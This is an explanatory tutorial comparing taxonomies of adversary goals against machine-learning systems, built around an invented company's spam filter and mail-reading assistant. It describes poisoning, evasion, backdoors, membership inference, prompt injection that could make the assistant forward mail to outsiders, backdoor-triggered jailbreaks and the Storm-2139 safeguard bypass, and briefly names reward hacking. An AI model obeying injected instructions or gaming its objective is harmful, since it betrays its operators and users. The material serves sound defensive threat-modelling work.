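# Classifying Adversary Goals in Machine-Learning Threat Models

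## What a threat model for a machine-learning system contains

A threat model describes what an adversary wants from a system, what the adversary can do to it and what the adversary knows about it. Security engineers write threat models so that they can simulate attacks and prepare for them before real ones occur. Machine-learning systems need their own threat models because they learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and adversaries can exploit this. An adversary who supplies a few of the training examples can change what the system learns. It is also possible to leave the training alone and look for inputs that the finished system gets wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies both kinds of attack. *Wild Patterns*, by Biggio and Roli, traces it to 2004, when researchers got spam emails past simple filters by changing a few words,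 without making the messages much harder to read.

In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) define a threat model by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, instead described it as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities, and counted knowledge among the capabilities. Keeping knowledge separate helps a reviewer, because knowledge and capabilities can vary independently. A former employee of the firm that built a mail filter may know every detail of it but be unable to alter it, while a stranger who knows nothing about it can send it as much mail as they like.

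An asset is whatever the defender wants to protect, such as a company's money, its correspondence or its staff's working time. Barreno and colleagues use "security goal" for a requirement whose violation wholly or partly compromises an asset. The term can mislead because a security goal belongs to the defender, and the adversary's goal is usually to violate it. An attack is a course of action by which an adversary pursues a goal. An adversary may be able to pursue the same goal through several attacks, and some techniques serve more than one goal. For this reason, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists some techniques under more than one goal.

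Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how much harm it would do, and a threat model provides neither estimate. Serban and colleagues point out that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker who may not exist, and that judging whether the model is realistic or complete requires knowing the application and its context. For a similar reason, Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

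### An invented mail system and four goals against it

In this invented example, a company receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its machine-learning filter blocks 950 of the malicious messages and wrongly blocks 99 of the 99,000 legitimate ones, or 0.1%.

| Messages per day | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
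| All | 1,049 | 98,951 | 100,000 |

Each day, the filter produces 99 false positives (harmless items flagged as harmful) and 50 false negatives (harmful items passed as harmless). The company would have to notice an attack on the filter against this baseline of everyday errors. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from their taxonomy, which covers only failures that an adversary causes.

Like any learned model, the filter has a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers fit a set of examples, each with a label such as "malicious" or "legitimate". In deployment, the model classifies messages that nobody has labelled. Every week, the company retrains the filter on messages that staff report as wrongly blocked or wrongly let through, then deploys it again.

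*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, studies a very similar arrangement, in which an organisation filters mail for many users and retrains its filter periodically, for example weekly. The attacks assume only that the adversary can send messages that the victim will then use for training. In the invented company, a member of staff has to report each message first, which is a small obstacle when the message plainly looks like spam.

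The company also runs an assistant built on a language model, a system that reads and writes text. The assistant reads delivered mail and can reply and send files. Any message the filter lets through therefore reaches the assistant as well as a person.

Four goals against this system will serve as examples:

- Goal A: the filter produces so many false positives that staff stop using it.
- Goal B: the filter blocks one supplier's bid on one day.
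- Goal C: one fraudulent message reaches the finance director.
- Goal D: the adversary finds out whether the company used one employee's message in training.

Goal A is general because the adversary meets it by harming the filter's overall performance and does not care which legitimate messages go missing. The other three are specific because only one chosen result counts as success. Nelson and colleagues describe precedents for Goals A and B: a spammer who wants to make a filter so useless that the victim turns it off, and a firm that wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching its recipient. If the invented company's staff turned their filter off, all 1,000 malicious messages would arrive each day instead of 50. Goal D can also do harm, because the training data here are user reports. An adversary who learns that a message was among them also learns that somebody at the company received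 and reported it.

### The basic kinds of attack

Evasion means changing an input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong output. Spammers misspell words that filters associate with spam, or pad a message with words typical of legitimate mail. According to Biggio and Roli, in 2005 they also began to put their text inside images, where text-based filters could not find it.

Poisoning means tampering with training data or with the model so that it learns something wrong. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends innocent messages made of the same words in a different order. A filter that looks only at individual words learns from those messages to accept the pitch. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam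 classifier so that later malicious mail would pass.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If the company's filter had a backdoor, an odd phrase in a signature line could get any message delivered without changing the error counts on all other mail.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Training fits a model closely to its own examples, so in one simple method the adversary measures the model's error on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold.

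In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user or operator. This works because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. For instance, an attacker could send the invented company a message with instructions for the assistant to forward certain mail to an outside address.

### What the adversary can do

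Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, which sort or score their inputs, from generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. The company's filter is predictive and its assistant is generative. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for predictive systems, shown here with what each would mean in the mail system.

| Capability | What it means | In the company's mail system |
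|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying some of the training examples | Sending messages that staff will report before the next retraining |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | Altering the stored filter, on the company's servers or at a supplier |
| Testing data control | Changing the inputs that the deployed model receives | Choosing the wording of a message |
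| Label limit | Having no control over the labels of training examples | Sending messages while staff decide how to mark them |
| Source code control | Modifying the code of the learning algorithm or of a library it uses | Tampering with an open-source package in the training software |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and receiving the model's outputs | Sending test messages and learning, perhaps from a recipient, which ones arrived |

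Label limit describes something the adversary lacks, but it is in this list because it changes which poisoning attacks are feasible. An outsider who writes to the company controls the text of a training example but has to guess its label. Nelson and colleagues built that restriction into their experiments by assuming that the victim always trains on attack messages as spam. They also let the adversary write the body of a message but not its headers.

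The list of capabilities for generative systems is shorter and includes resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that a model will read while it works. Anyone whose mail gets past the filter has a form of resource control over the company's assistant.

A capability should be described with a quantity, because "training data control" could mean one message a month or half the training set. In the experiments of Nelson and colleagues, an adversary who wrote 1% of the training messages, 101 of them added to a set of 10,000, could make the filter useless. If the invented company trained on everything it received, 1% of a week's mail would be about 7,000 messages. It trains only on the smaller pool of messages that users report, so the adversary needs fewer messages to reach the same share. The unit of measurement also matters. The attack messages were very long, and at 2%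 of the messages they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined. An engineer who counted only messages would greatly underestimate the size of the intrusion.

When an attacker's capabilities are uncertain, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate them, as is customary in computer security. This is sound practice for testing a defence but a poor way to predict which attacks will happen, because an adversary with unlimited powers can reach every goal on the list.

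### What the adversary knows

Biggio and Roli divide knowledge of a learned system into four components: the training data D; the features X, which are the input properties the model uses; the learning algorithm f and the objective it minimises in training; and the trained parameters w. They write the adversary's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w) and put a hat over any component the adversary has to estimate.

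A white-box attack assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system, θ = (D, X, f, w). Few outsiders know this much, but assuming the worst case gives an upper bound on how far an attack can degrade the system.

In a gray-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge of the system. In a typical version, θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ), meaning the adversary knows the features and the type of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the parameters. The adversary then collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it, develops an attack against the substitute and tries it on the real system. Other combinations also count as gray-box, such as knowing the model and its parameters but not the training data.

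In a black-box attack, the adversary can do little more than send inputs and observe outputs, so the adversary's knowledge is written θ = (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), with a hat on every component. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Biggio and Roli call this setting "zero-knowledge" but caution that the adversary always knows something about the system. The adversary knows what task it performs and can infer from that roughly what data it was trained on. The adversary must also have some idea of which features matter, because changing anything else would not affect the output. For example, someone attacking the company's filter knows without inside help that it was trained on business email and that it responds to wording.

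Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who got past Proofpoint's email security product by training their own substitute model and applying what they learned from it to the real system. This was a demonstration and did not lead to attacks by criminals.

The white-to-black scale measures only knowledge of the model, but for some goals other knowledge matters more. An adversary who wants the supplier's bid blocked has to predict its wording. Nelson and colleagues simulated an attacker who guessed some of the words in a target email and sent spam containing them, so that the filter would associate those words with spam. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 target emails. A rival bidder who knows the supplier's product names and usual bid template may need to know very little about the filter.

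### Why "attacks on the filter" is too coarse

Suppose a review of the mail system lists "attacks on the filter" as a threat. The phrase covers all four goals, but they require different evidence and different defences. An adversary who achieves goal A raises the daily false positives from 99 to a number that staff cannot ignore, so the company can watch for it in its ordinary statistics. If everything else stays the same, goal B raises false positives from 99 to 100 on a single day and goal C raises false negatives from 50 to 51, so neither would stand out. Goal D changes neither count. Checking user reports before each retraining hinders an adversary who poisons the filter for goal A or B, but it does not stop a fraudster who rewords a message to reach the finance director. Goal D requires limits on what the filter's outputs reveal about its training data. An engineer who is told only about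 "attacks on the filter" will probably monitor the overall error rate, find it steady at about 149 mistakes in 100,000 messages, and report that the threat is under control on the day the bid disappears.

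## Naming the property the adversary attacks

Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property they violate. The three traditional properties are confidentiality (the system does not disclose what it should keep secret), integrity (it gives correct outputs) and availability (people can use it when they need it). Most published schemes for classifying attacks on machine learning start from these three terms but define them differently. The same goal can therefore be an attack on availability in one scheme and on integrity in another, so a reviewer has to know which scheme a threat model uses.

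### Barreno's framework

Barreno and colleagues published a first version of their framework in 2006 and a fuller one in 2010. They describe an attack by its position on three axes:

- Influence: an attack on training, such as poisoning, is causative, and an attack on the finished system, such as evasion, is exploratory.
- Security violation: the attack harms either integrity or availability.
- Specificity: the attack is aimed at one chosen input, at a wide class of inputs, or somewhere in between.

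In the 2010 version, an adversary who causes false negatives violates integrity, and one who causes false positives usually violates availability. Barreno and colleagues define the integrity goal as keeping attackers away from the assets being protected. The invented company's filter stands between outside senders and those assets, so every malicious message it delivers violates integrity. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation. A filter that blocks legitimate mail interferes with normal operation, even if the mail server is running and not overloaded. If an attack raised the filter's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 10%, 9,900 legitimate messages would go missing each day, and the people waiting for them would experience something close to an outage.

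The 2006 definition of an availability attack was stricter, requiring so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system became effectively unusable. Goal A (so many false positives that staff abandon the filter) meets that standard, but goal B (one blocked bid) does not. Nelson and colleagues, from the same research group, later classed the attack on a competitor's bid as a targeted availability attack, meaning one aimed at a chosen message. The 2010 definition also allows this classification because it doesn't require a minimum number of false positives.

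This framework suits detectors much better than other systems. When a model that routes mail to sales, legal or accounts makes a mistake, the mistake is neither a false positive nor a false negative in the relevant sense. The security violation axis also has no position for confidentiality, so it doesn't cover goal D (finding out whether one employee's message was in the training data).

Barreno and colleagues also use "integrity" in an unusual way, to mean the integrity of the assets behind the filter. If they meant the correctness of the filter's outputs, a false positive would violate integrity just as much as a false negative does. Most of the later disagreement about goal B comes from the difference between these two meanings.

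### The goals in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues set out to unify earlier classifications under a standard terminology. They name three goals for predictive systems, add a fourth for generative ones, and give each an identifier that other documents can cite.

| Goal | Identifier | What the adversary wants | In the company's mail system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | NISTAML.01 | To disrupt other users' timely and reliable access to the system | Staff stop using the filter (goal A) |
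| Integrity violation | NISTAML.02 | To make the system perform badly at its task and produce outputs that suit the adversary | The filter blocks the bid (goal B) or delivers the fraudulent message (goal C) |
| Privacy compromise | NISTAML.03 | To obtain restricted or proprietary information from the system | The adversary learns whether an employee's message was in the training data (goal D) |
| Misuse enablement | NISTAML.04 | To get around technical restrictions that the owner of a generative system has placed on its use | A user talks the assistant into writing something the company has set it to refuse |

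Availability breakdown covers two different situations. In an energy-latency attack, the adversary sends inputs that make a model use far more energy and time than usual, so that it answers slowly or not at all. Any answers it does give may still be correct. In availability poisoning, the model answers at its normal speed but is wrong so often that nobody can rely on it. An engineer who reads "availability" as "uptime" will recognise only the energy-latency attack.

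The definitions do not cleanly separate availability from integrity. Goal A also meets the definition of an integrity violation, because it makes the filter perform badly in a way that suits the adversary. For poisoning attacks, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two by how many inputs are affected. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all inputs, whereas targeted poisoning and backdoors violate integrity on a small set of chosen inputs. By this criterion, goal A is an availability breakdown and goal B is an integrity violation, although both consist entirely of false positives.

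Vassilev and colleagues give an example that Barreno's rule would classify differently. Some industrial plants use machine learning to detect cyberattacks on their control systems, and operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later misses real attacks. Those misses are false negatives, so Barreno and colleagues would call the attack an integrity violation, but Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under availability poisoning.

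Breadth does not settle every case either. Researchers found a universal evasion attack, one that worked on many malicious files, against the security firm Cylance's AI malware detector. This taxonomy still puts evasion under integrity, however many inputs it affects. Attacks on a subpopulation are also borderline. An adversary might poison the company's filter so that it blocks mail from every supplier in one region. Vassilev and colleagues discuss subpopulation attacks together with targeted poisoning, which puts them under integrity, but if the region has enough suppliers, the effect on staff could resemble goal A.

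#### Why misuse is separate

Misuse needs its own category because it can happen while a system stays available, keeps its data confidential and does what its user asks. Suppose the company has set its assistant to refuse to write messages in the chief executive's name, and an employee persuades it to write one. Everyone can still use the assistant, no secret has leaked, and the user got what they asked for, but the owner's restriction failed. A separate category keeps attacks by users apart from attacks on users in the register, although this case could also be called an integrity violation, since the assistant departed from its owner's objectives.

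Vassilev and colleagues do not divide misuse by the type of harmful output, because, they say, adversaries often use the same techniques to get around restrictions on different models and for different purposes. This is convenient for studying the techniques, but it makes "misuse" nearly useless as an entry in a risk register, since a company has to state which restricted output it is worried about before anyone can estimate the harm.

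#### Why NIST writes "privacy"

Security engineers would normally describe goal D as an attack on confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that researchers in adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" as the broader term. "Privacy" covers attacks that extract details of the model, such as its parameters or architecture, as well as attacks that expose its training data.

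Besides membership inference, attacks on the training data include data reconstruction, in which the adversary tries to recover the content of the data. In attribute inference, the adversary already knows part of a record and tries to infer a sensitive detail. In property inference, the adversary tries to learn something about the training set as a whole, such as what share of the company's reported messages came from its legal department, without identifying any one of them.

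For generative systems, privacy compromise also includes information that the model can access while it runs. Tricking the company's assistant into revealing a contract from its mailbox is a privacy compromise even if the contract was never in training data.

The word "privacy" can mislead people outside the field. Theft of the filter's parameters may reveal nothing about any person, so a data-protection officer may have no reason to be interested, while the company's lawyers may care a great deal. "Confidentiality" also has a drawback, because engineers can keep data confidential during training and still leave the finished model open to attack. Cryptographic methods let a company train a model while hiding the data from whoever performs the computation, but an adversary who can query the resulting model may still extract information about that data. Encrypting its user reports would therefore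 not be enough to protect the company against goal D.

### A technique does not reveal its goal

The index to NIST's taxonomy lists several forms of poisoning in more than one place.

| Technique | Where it appears for predictive systems | Where it appears for generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label poisoning, in which the adversary cannot choose the training labels (NISTAML.012) | Availability and integrity | Not listed |
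| Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Availability | Availability and integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Integrity | Integrity and privacy |
| Model poisoning, in which the adversary changes the model directly | Availability (NISTAML.011), integrity (NISTAML.026) and supply chain (NISTAML.051) | Supply chain (NISTAML.051) |

Poisoning can also serve misuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a chosen word or phrase work as a universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Prompt injection appears under all four goals.

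The company's mail system shows that one technique can serve different goals. An outsider who sends messages for staff to report is attempting clean-label poisoning, because the staff choose the labels. If the messages are full of words common to all business correspondence and staff report them as malicious, the filter will start to block ordinary mail, which is goal A. If the messages contain the supplier's product names instead, the filter will learn to block the bid, which is goal B. For goal C, the adversary could copy the spammer with the watch pitch by sending harmless messages that contain the vocabulary of a planned fraud, and rely on staff to report any that the filter wrongly blocks. All three adversaries use the same mailbox and the same weekly retraining, so an investigator has to work out the sender's goal from the words the messages share.

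The identifiers do not solve this problem. For example, NISTAML.013 appears under integrity for generative systems, even though its prefix, NISTAML.01, denotes availability. A threat model should therefore cite the goal's identifier as well as the technique's.

### Criticism of NIST's earlier draft

NIST published a draft of its taxonomy in 2019 as NISTIR 8269. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University criticised it for being organised around the properties of algorithms rather than the goals of adversaries. The objection matters because people writing threat models usually start from something an adversary might want. For example, a company worried about losing a bid cannot look up its problem in a classification that begins with types of algorithm.

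The 2025 edition largely answers this criticism. Goals are now a separate dimension that organises the index and the main diagrams. In the diagrams, each goal is at the centre of a circle, with the capabilities an adversary needs around the edge and the techniques outside. A reader can start from "integrity violation" and work outwards to the attacks that produce it.

Vassilev and colleagues define goals by the system properties that attackers seek to violate, but few adversaries think in those terms. The rival bidder wants a contract, and someone still has to translate that into a false positive on one message and then into an integrity violation. The detailed chapters on predictive systems are still organized by attack, with one each for evasion, poisoning and privacy. The index also lists "supply chain attacks" (NISTAML.05) as a fifth top-level entry alongside the four goals. A supply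 chain is a route into a system, and an adversary who tampers with a supplier's model could be pursuing any of those goals. A reviewer should therefore not accept "supply chain attack" as a description of the adversary's goal.

### The Impact tactic in MITRE ATLAS

*ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues the steps adversaries take when they attack AI systems. It lists tactics, which are an adversary's purposes at particular points in an operation, and techniques, which are ways to achieve those purposes. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, from Reconnaissance to Impact.

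Impact covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or to erode confidence in them. It is the closest thing in the catalogue to a list of final goals, and includes these techniques:

| Technique | Identifier | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | AML.T0015 | Gets an input past a model that should have recognised it |
| Denial of AI Service | AML.T0029 | Overloads a system with requests or with inputs that need heavy, useless computation |
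| Erode AI Model Integrity | AML.T0031 | Degrades a model's performance so that people lose confidence in it over time |
| Cost Harvesting | AML.T0034 | Drives up what the victim pays to run its AI services |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | AML.T0046 | Causes extra detections so that analysts waste time reviewing them |
| External Harms | AML.T0048 | Causes harm outside the attacked system |
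| Erode Dataset Integrity | AML.T0059 | Poisons or manipulates part of a dataset so that it is less useful and less trusted |
| Machine Compromise | AML.T0112 | Takes control of a computer through an AI agent running on it, or through a model or dataset containing malicious code |

External Harms has five sub-types. Financial Harm is the loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay. Reputational Harm is damage to public trust in an organisation. Societal Harm affects the general public or a vulnerable group, while User Harm affects individual victims rather than the organisation. AI Intellectual Property Theft is the economic damage an adversary causes by stealing a model or its training data.

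Goal A fits Erode AI Model Integrity well. MITRE describes a victim that spends time and money on repairs while its staff go back to doing the work by hand, as would happen if the company abandoned its filter. But Barreno and Vassilev both classify goal A as an attack on availability, so someone who matched entries by the word "integrity" would put it in the wrong category.

MITRE also uses purpose to distinguish attacks whose traffic may look identical. A flood of difficult queries is Denial of AI Service if the adversary wants to stop the system, and Cost Harvesting if the adversary wants the victim to receive a large bill. It is neither if the adversary wants the computing power for their own use, which MITRE calls "resource hijacking" and contrasts with Cost Harvesting. Vassilev and colleagues would classify the first two as availability attacks when the queries are designed to exhaust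 a model's resources. The distinction is useful to a company that pays per query, because automatically adding servers might defeat an attempt to shut down its assistant but would increase the bill.

Goal B has no close match among these techniques. It leaves the filter's overall performance almost unchanged, so Erode AI Model Integrity describes it poorly. MITRE's general description of Impact fits better, because it includes cases where a business process looks fine after an adversary has altered it for their benefit. A reviewer could record the supplier's lost contract under External Harms and describe the blocked bid in words.

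Goal C corresponds to Evade AI Model, a technique that appears under three tactics. Getting the message through may be a way into the company (Initial Access), a way to avoid its security software (Defense Evasion) or the outcome the adversary wanted (Impact). If the finance director pays a false invoice, Financial Harm describes the result more precisely.

Goal D appears under Exfiltration, the tactic for stealing information, as Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000), and not under Impact. MITRE defines Impact mainly by harm to availability and integrity, and mentions confidentiality only to note that an adversary might use an Impact technique to cover up a breach. A reviewer who treated Impact as a complete list of goals would leave goal D out.

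Impact also includes consequences that an adversary may not have sought. MITRE describes how a group, Storm-2139, used customers' exposed credentials to enter accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed the service's safeguards, and sold access to it. Buyers generated abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. MITRE classifies bypassing the safeguards as Defense Evasion, and lists Societal Harm from the images and Financial Harm to the account holders under Impact. The group presumably wanted the income from selling access. The account holders' losses belong in an assessment of harm, but a defender cannot learn much from them about what attracted the attackers.

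For this reason, the catalogue works best as a record of how an operation unfolds. It helps a reviewer check that a threat model includes every step between the first message and the final loss. MITRE also labels techniques by how far people have observed or demonstrated them, which helps in judging likelihood but does not affect what a goal is.

### Microsoft's intentional and unintentional failures

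All of the schemes so far assume an adversary. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) covers both deliberate attacks and accidents. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard University, wrote it to give engineers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. They say Microsoft used the classification to change its software development process across the company.

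An intentional failure is one that an active adversary causes in pursuit of a goal, such as a wrong classification, access to private training data or theft of the underlying algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces an outcome that is formally correct but completely unsafe. Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. The unintentional ones include reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted, and distributional shift, in which conditions change and the system cannot adapt.

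The difference can be hard to apply during an incident. Suppose the company's false positives rise from 99 a day to 400. An adversary may have poisoned the weekly retraining, or several suppliers may have adopted a new invoicing system in the same week, so their messages no longer resemble the ones the filter learned from. The error counts would look the same in both cases. An incident report should allow the cause to be recorded as unknown, because a team that has to choose immediately may stop looking for an attacker too soon or search for one who does not exist.

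For each intentional failure, Siva Kumar and colleagues identify which of confidentiality, integrity and availability it compromises. Their definitions come from traditional security. Confidentiality means only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability means authorised parties can access it.

Under these definitions, poisoning violates integrity because an outsider has changed the model, whatever the outsider hoped to achieve. The paper puts targeted and indiscriminate poisoning in the same row and labels both as integrity, even though it describes the aim of indiscriminate poisoning as an effect like denial of service. Goals A and B therefore have the same label.

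The Microsoft and NIST schemes can classify the same experiment differently. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate poisoning with research on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The researchers made 8% of the training data malicious and changed the dose by 75.06% for half of the patients. The Microsoft scheme classifies this as a violation of integrity, while Vassilev and colleagues cite the same research as an example of availability poisoning. Each label follows from its own scheme, but "availability" would be a strange description of the harm to a patient who received the wrong dose.

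The authorisation definition also fits some attacks badly. Someone who rewords a fraudulent message until the filter accepts it has not modified the filter. Siva Kumar and colleagues still classify this kind of attack as an integrity violation, and they appear to be using the word in its other sense, that the system's outputs are correct.

They also classify failures by whether the attacker breaks traditional rules of access, which the other schemes address less directly. In seven of the eleven intentional failures, including evasion, poisoning and membership inference, they say the attacker breaks no such rules, because the attacker sends data or queries through the same channels as a legitimate user. The other four involve a malicious provider, a compromised supply chain, a backdoor or an ordinary software vulnerability, and do violate access rules. At the invented company, an adversary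 could pursue goals A, B and C just by sending email, so a search of the login records for intruders could find nothing in all three cases.

### The four goals in each scheme

The table below assumes that the adversary uses poisoning for goals A and B, a reworded message for goal C and membership inference for goal D. The assumption matters most in the last column, because Siva Kumar and colleagues assign properties to attacks rather than to goals.

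| Goal | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | Siva Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff stop using the filter because of false positives | Availability | Availability breakdown | Erode AI Model Integrity, under Impact | Integrity |
| B: the filter blocks one supplier's bid | Availability | Integrity violation | No close match; External Harms for the resulting loss | Integrity |
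| C: one fraudulent message reaches the finance director | Integrity | Integrity violation | Evade AI Model, under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact | Integrity |
| D: the adversary learns whether one message was in the training data | No category | Privacy compromise | Infer Training Data Membership, under Exfiltration | Confidentiality |

The schemes come closest to agreement on goal C, where a malicious message gets through, so the filter has both failed to protect the company and given a wrong output. In goal B, the filter gives a wrong output without letting a malicious message through. Barreno and colleagues classify this as a loss of availability because the legitimate sender cannot get a message through. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a loss of integrity because the filter still works for everyone else but has given one wrong output that is useful to the adversary.

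Both readings are reasonable, but they can lead a company to different defences. Vassilev and colleagues report that defenders can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard performance measures, because it causes a large decline in them, but that targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. Suppose one engineer uses Barreno's framework to record goal B as an availability attack, and another looks up "availability" in NIST's taxonomy. The second engineer will find advice to watch the filter's overall performance, where one blocked bid would not stand out.

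NIST's taxonomy is probably the best default for a new threat model. It covers both the filter and the assistant, it has a place for all four goals, and its identifiers make cross-references easy. ATLAS is a useful addition when a team wants to trace the steps of an attack, and Microsoft's scheme suits a register that also includes accidents. Barreno's framework is still worth knowing because much of the research on spam filters and intrusion detectors uses its terms.

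Whatever the choice, a risk register should describe the adversary's desired result in ordinary words before it gives any label. It should then name the property together with the scheme and edition. Vassilev and colleagues write that NIST intends to update its taxonomy, so "integrity violation" alone may become ambiguous even within one organisation. The technique needs a separate field, since a company may discover a second way to reach the same goal. An entry for goal B could look like this:

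| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Desired result | The filter blocks a named supplier's bid on the closing day |
| Error required | One false positive, on a chosen message |
| Property and scheme | Integrity violation, NISTAML.02 (NIST AI 100-2, March 2025) |
| Label in other schemes | Availability in Barreno and colleagues, 2010 |
| Possible technique | Targeted poisoning through user reports, NISTAML.024 |
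| Who is harmed | The supplier loses a contract; the company may pay more for a worse offer |
| Later consequences | The supplier may complain or stop bidding |

The separate field for later consequences matters even more for goal A. The attack first reduces availability, as legitimate mail disappears. If staff respond by turning off the filter, they also lose their protection against malicious mail. Readers of a register that records only "availability" will plan for missing mail but may not prepare for the fraud and malware that follow.

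## Stating how specific the goal is

The property an adversary attacks identifies the kind of failure they want, but not how much of it or on which inputs. In NIST's taxonomy, getting one false invoice to the finance director and getting a whole family of malware past the filter are both integrity violations. A threat model should distinguish these two goals. The usual word for the difference is "targeted", but publications use it to mean several different things, so a little notation helps.

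### General and specific goals in symbols

Let f be a trained model, x an input, f(x) the model's output and y the correct output. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how wrong an output is. In its simplest form it equals 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The expected loss is the average over all the inputs the model meets in use:

E[L(f(x), y)]

With the simple loss, this is the error rate. The company's filter makes 149 mistakes in 100,000 messages, so its expected loss is 0.00149.

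An adversary with a general goal wants to raise the expected loss and doesn't care which inputs contribute to it. Suppose staff would abandon the filter (goal A) if it blocked 10% of legitimate mail. It would then make 9,900 false positives a day on top of its usual 50 false negatives, for an expected loss of 0.0995. An adversary with a specific goal wants

f(x*) = y*

where x* is a chosen input and y* is a chosen output. For goal B, x* is the supplier's bid and y* is "blocked". Success raises the expected loss from 0.00149 to 0.00150.

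Many goals fall between these two, such as getting the filter to block mail from every supplier in one region. All of these goals can be stated as a set of inputs, S, and a condition on the model's outputs for S. For goal B, S contains one message. For the regional goal, S is all the mail from those suppliers, and the condition might be that the filter blocks at least half of it.

The condition has to state how many of the inputs in S the adversary needs. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses "indiscriminate" both for an adversary who wants a detector to permit at least one intrusion of any kind and for one who wants enough errors to make the detector unusable. Neither cares much which inputs go wrong, but the first needs only one success, while the second may need thousands. Only the second has a general goal, because a single missed intrusion hardly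 affects overall performance.

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described the spectrum of specificity with a cost function, which assigns a number to each combination of input, correct label and predicted label. A targeted attack concentrates high cost on a few inputs, and an indiscriminate attack spreads it over many. Unlike the error rate, a cost function lets the company give the bid a far higher cost than a newsletter. The spammer with the watch pitch is near the targeted end if only that pitch will do, and closer to the indiscriminate end if any of many variants would work as well.

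### Which error the adversary needs

The company's filter has only one wrong output for any given message. A model with more than two outputs can be wrong in several ways, and the adversary may or may not care which. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "error specificity" for this distinction. An adversary with an error-generic goal accepts any wrong class, while one with an error-specific goal wants a particular wrong class. Biggio and Roli use the same definitions.

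Error specificity is independent of how many inputs the adversary cares about. Suppose the company also has a model that routes incoming mail to sales, legal or accounts:

| | Any wrong output will do | Only one wrong output will do |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen input | A customer's complaint goes to any team except legal | The complaint goes to sales |
| Inputs in general | So much mail goes to the wrong team that staff sort it by hand | Misrouted mail piles up in sales |

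An adversary's goal can also be error-specific or error-generic when the model predicts a number. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) explains that an error-specific adversary might want such a model to overestimate, while an error-generic adversary would accept errors in either direction.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also write the two kinds of goal as objectives for a poisoning attack, which they formulate as one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the victim trains a model on clean data D_tr together with the adversary's poison D_c, and obtains the parameters ŵ that best fit the combined set. In the outer problem, the adversary chooses D_c so that those parameters achieve the goal, and measures how well they do so on a separate set of clean examples, D_val.

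- Error-generic: choose D_c to maximise L(D_val, ŵ).
- Error-specific: choose D_c to maximise −L(D′_val, ŵ).

The set D′_val contains the same inputs as D_val, but with labels chosen by the adversary. The minus sign is needed because the adversary wants the poisoned model to have a low loss on those labels, meaning that it agrees with them. Some of the chosen labels can be correct. An adversary who relabels one complaint as "sales" and keeps every other label wants a model that works normally except on that complaint. Relabelling more of the set makes the goal less specific.

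These objectives specify what an adversary tries to increase or decrease, but not how large a change counts as success. Designing an attack doesn't require such a threshold, but a threat model needs one, such as the 10% assumed for goal A. Otherwise, every small rise in the error rate would count as success.

Muñoz-González and colleagues do not consider error-specific attacks a plausible separate case when there are only two classes. An adversary may still want only one of the two kinds of error, but can specify this by choosing the inputs. For example, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observes that defenders of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. S then contains only malicious programs, so any error on them is the kind the adversary wants.

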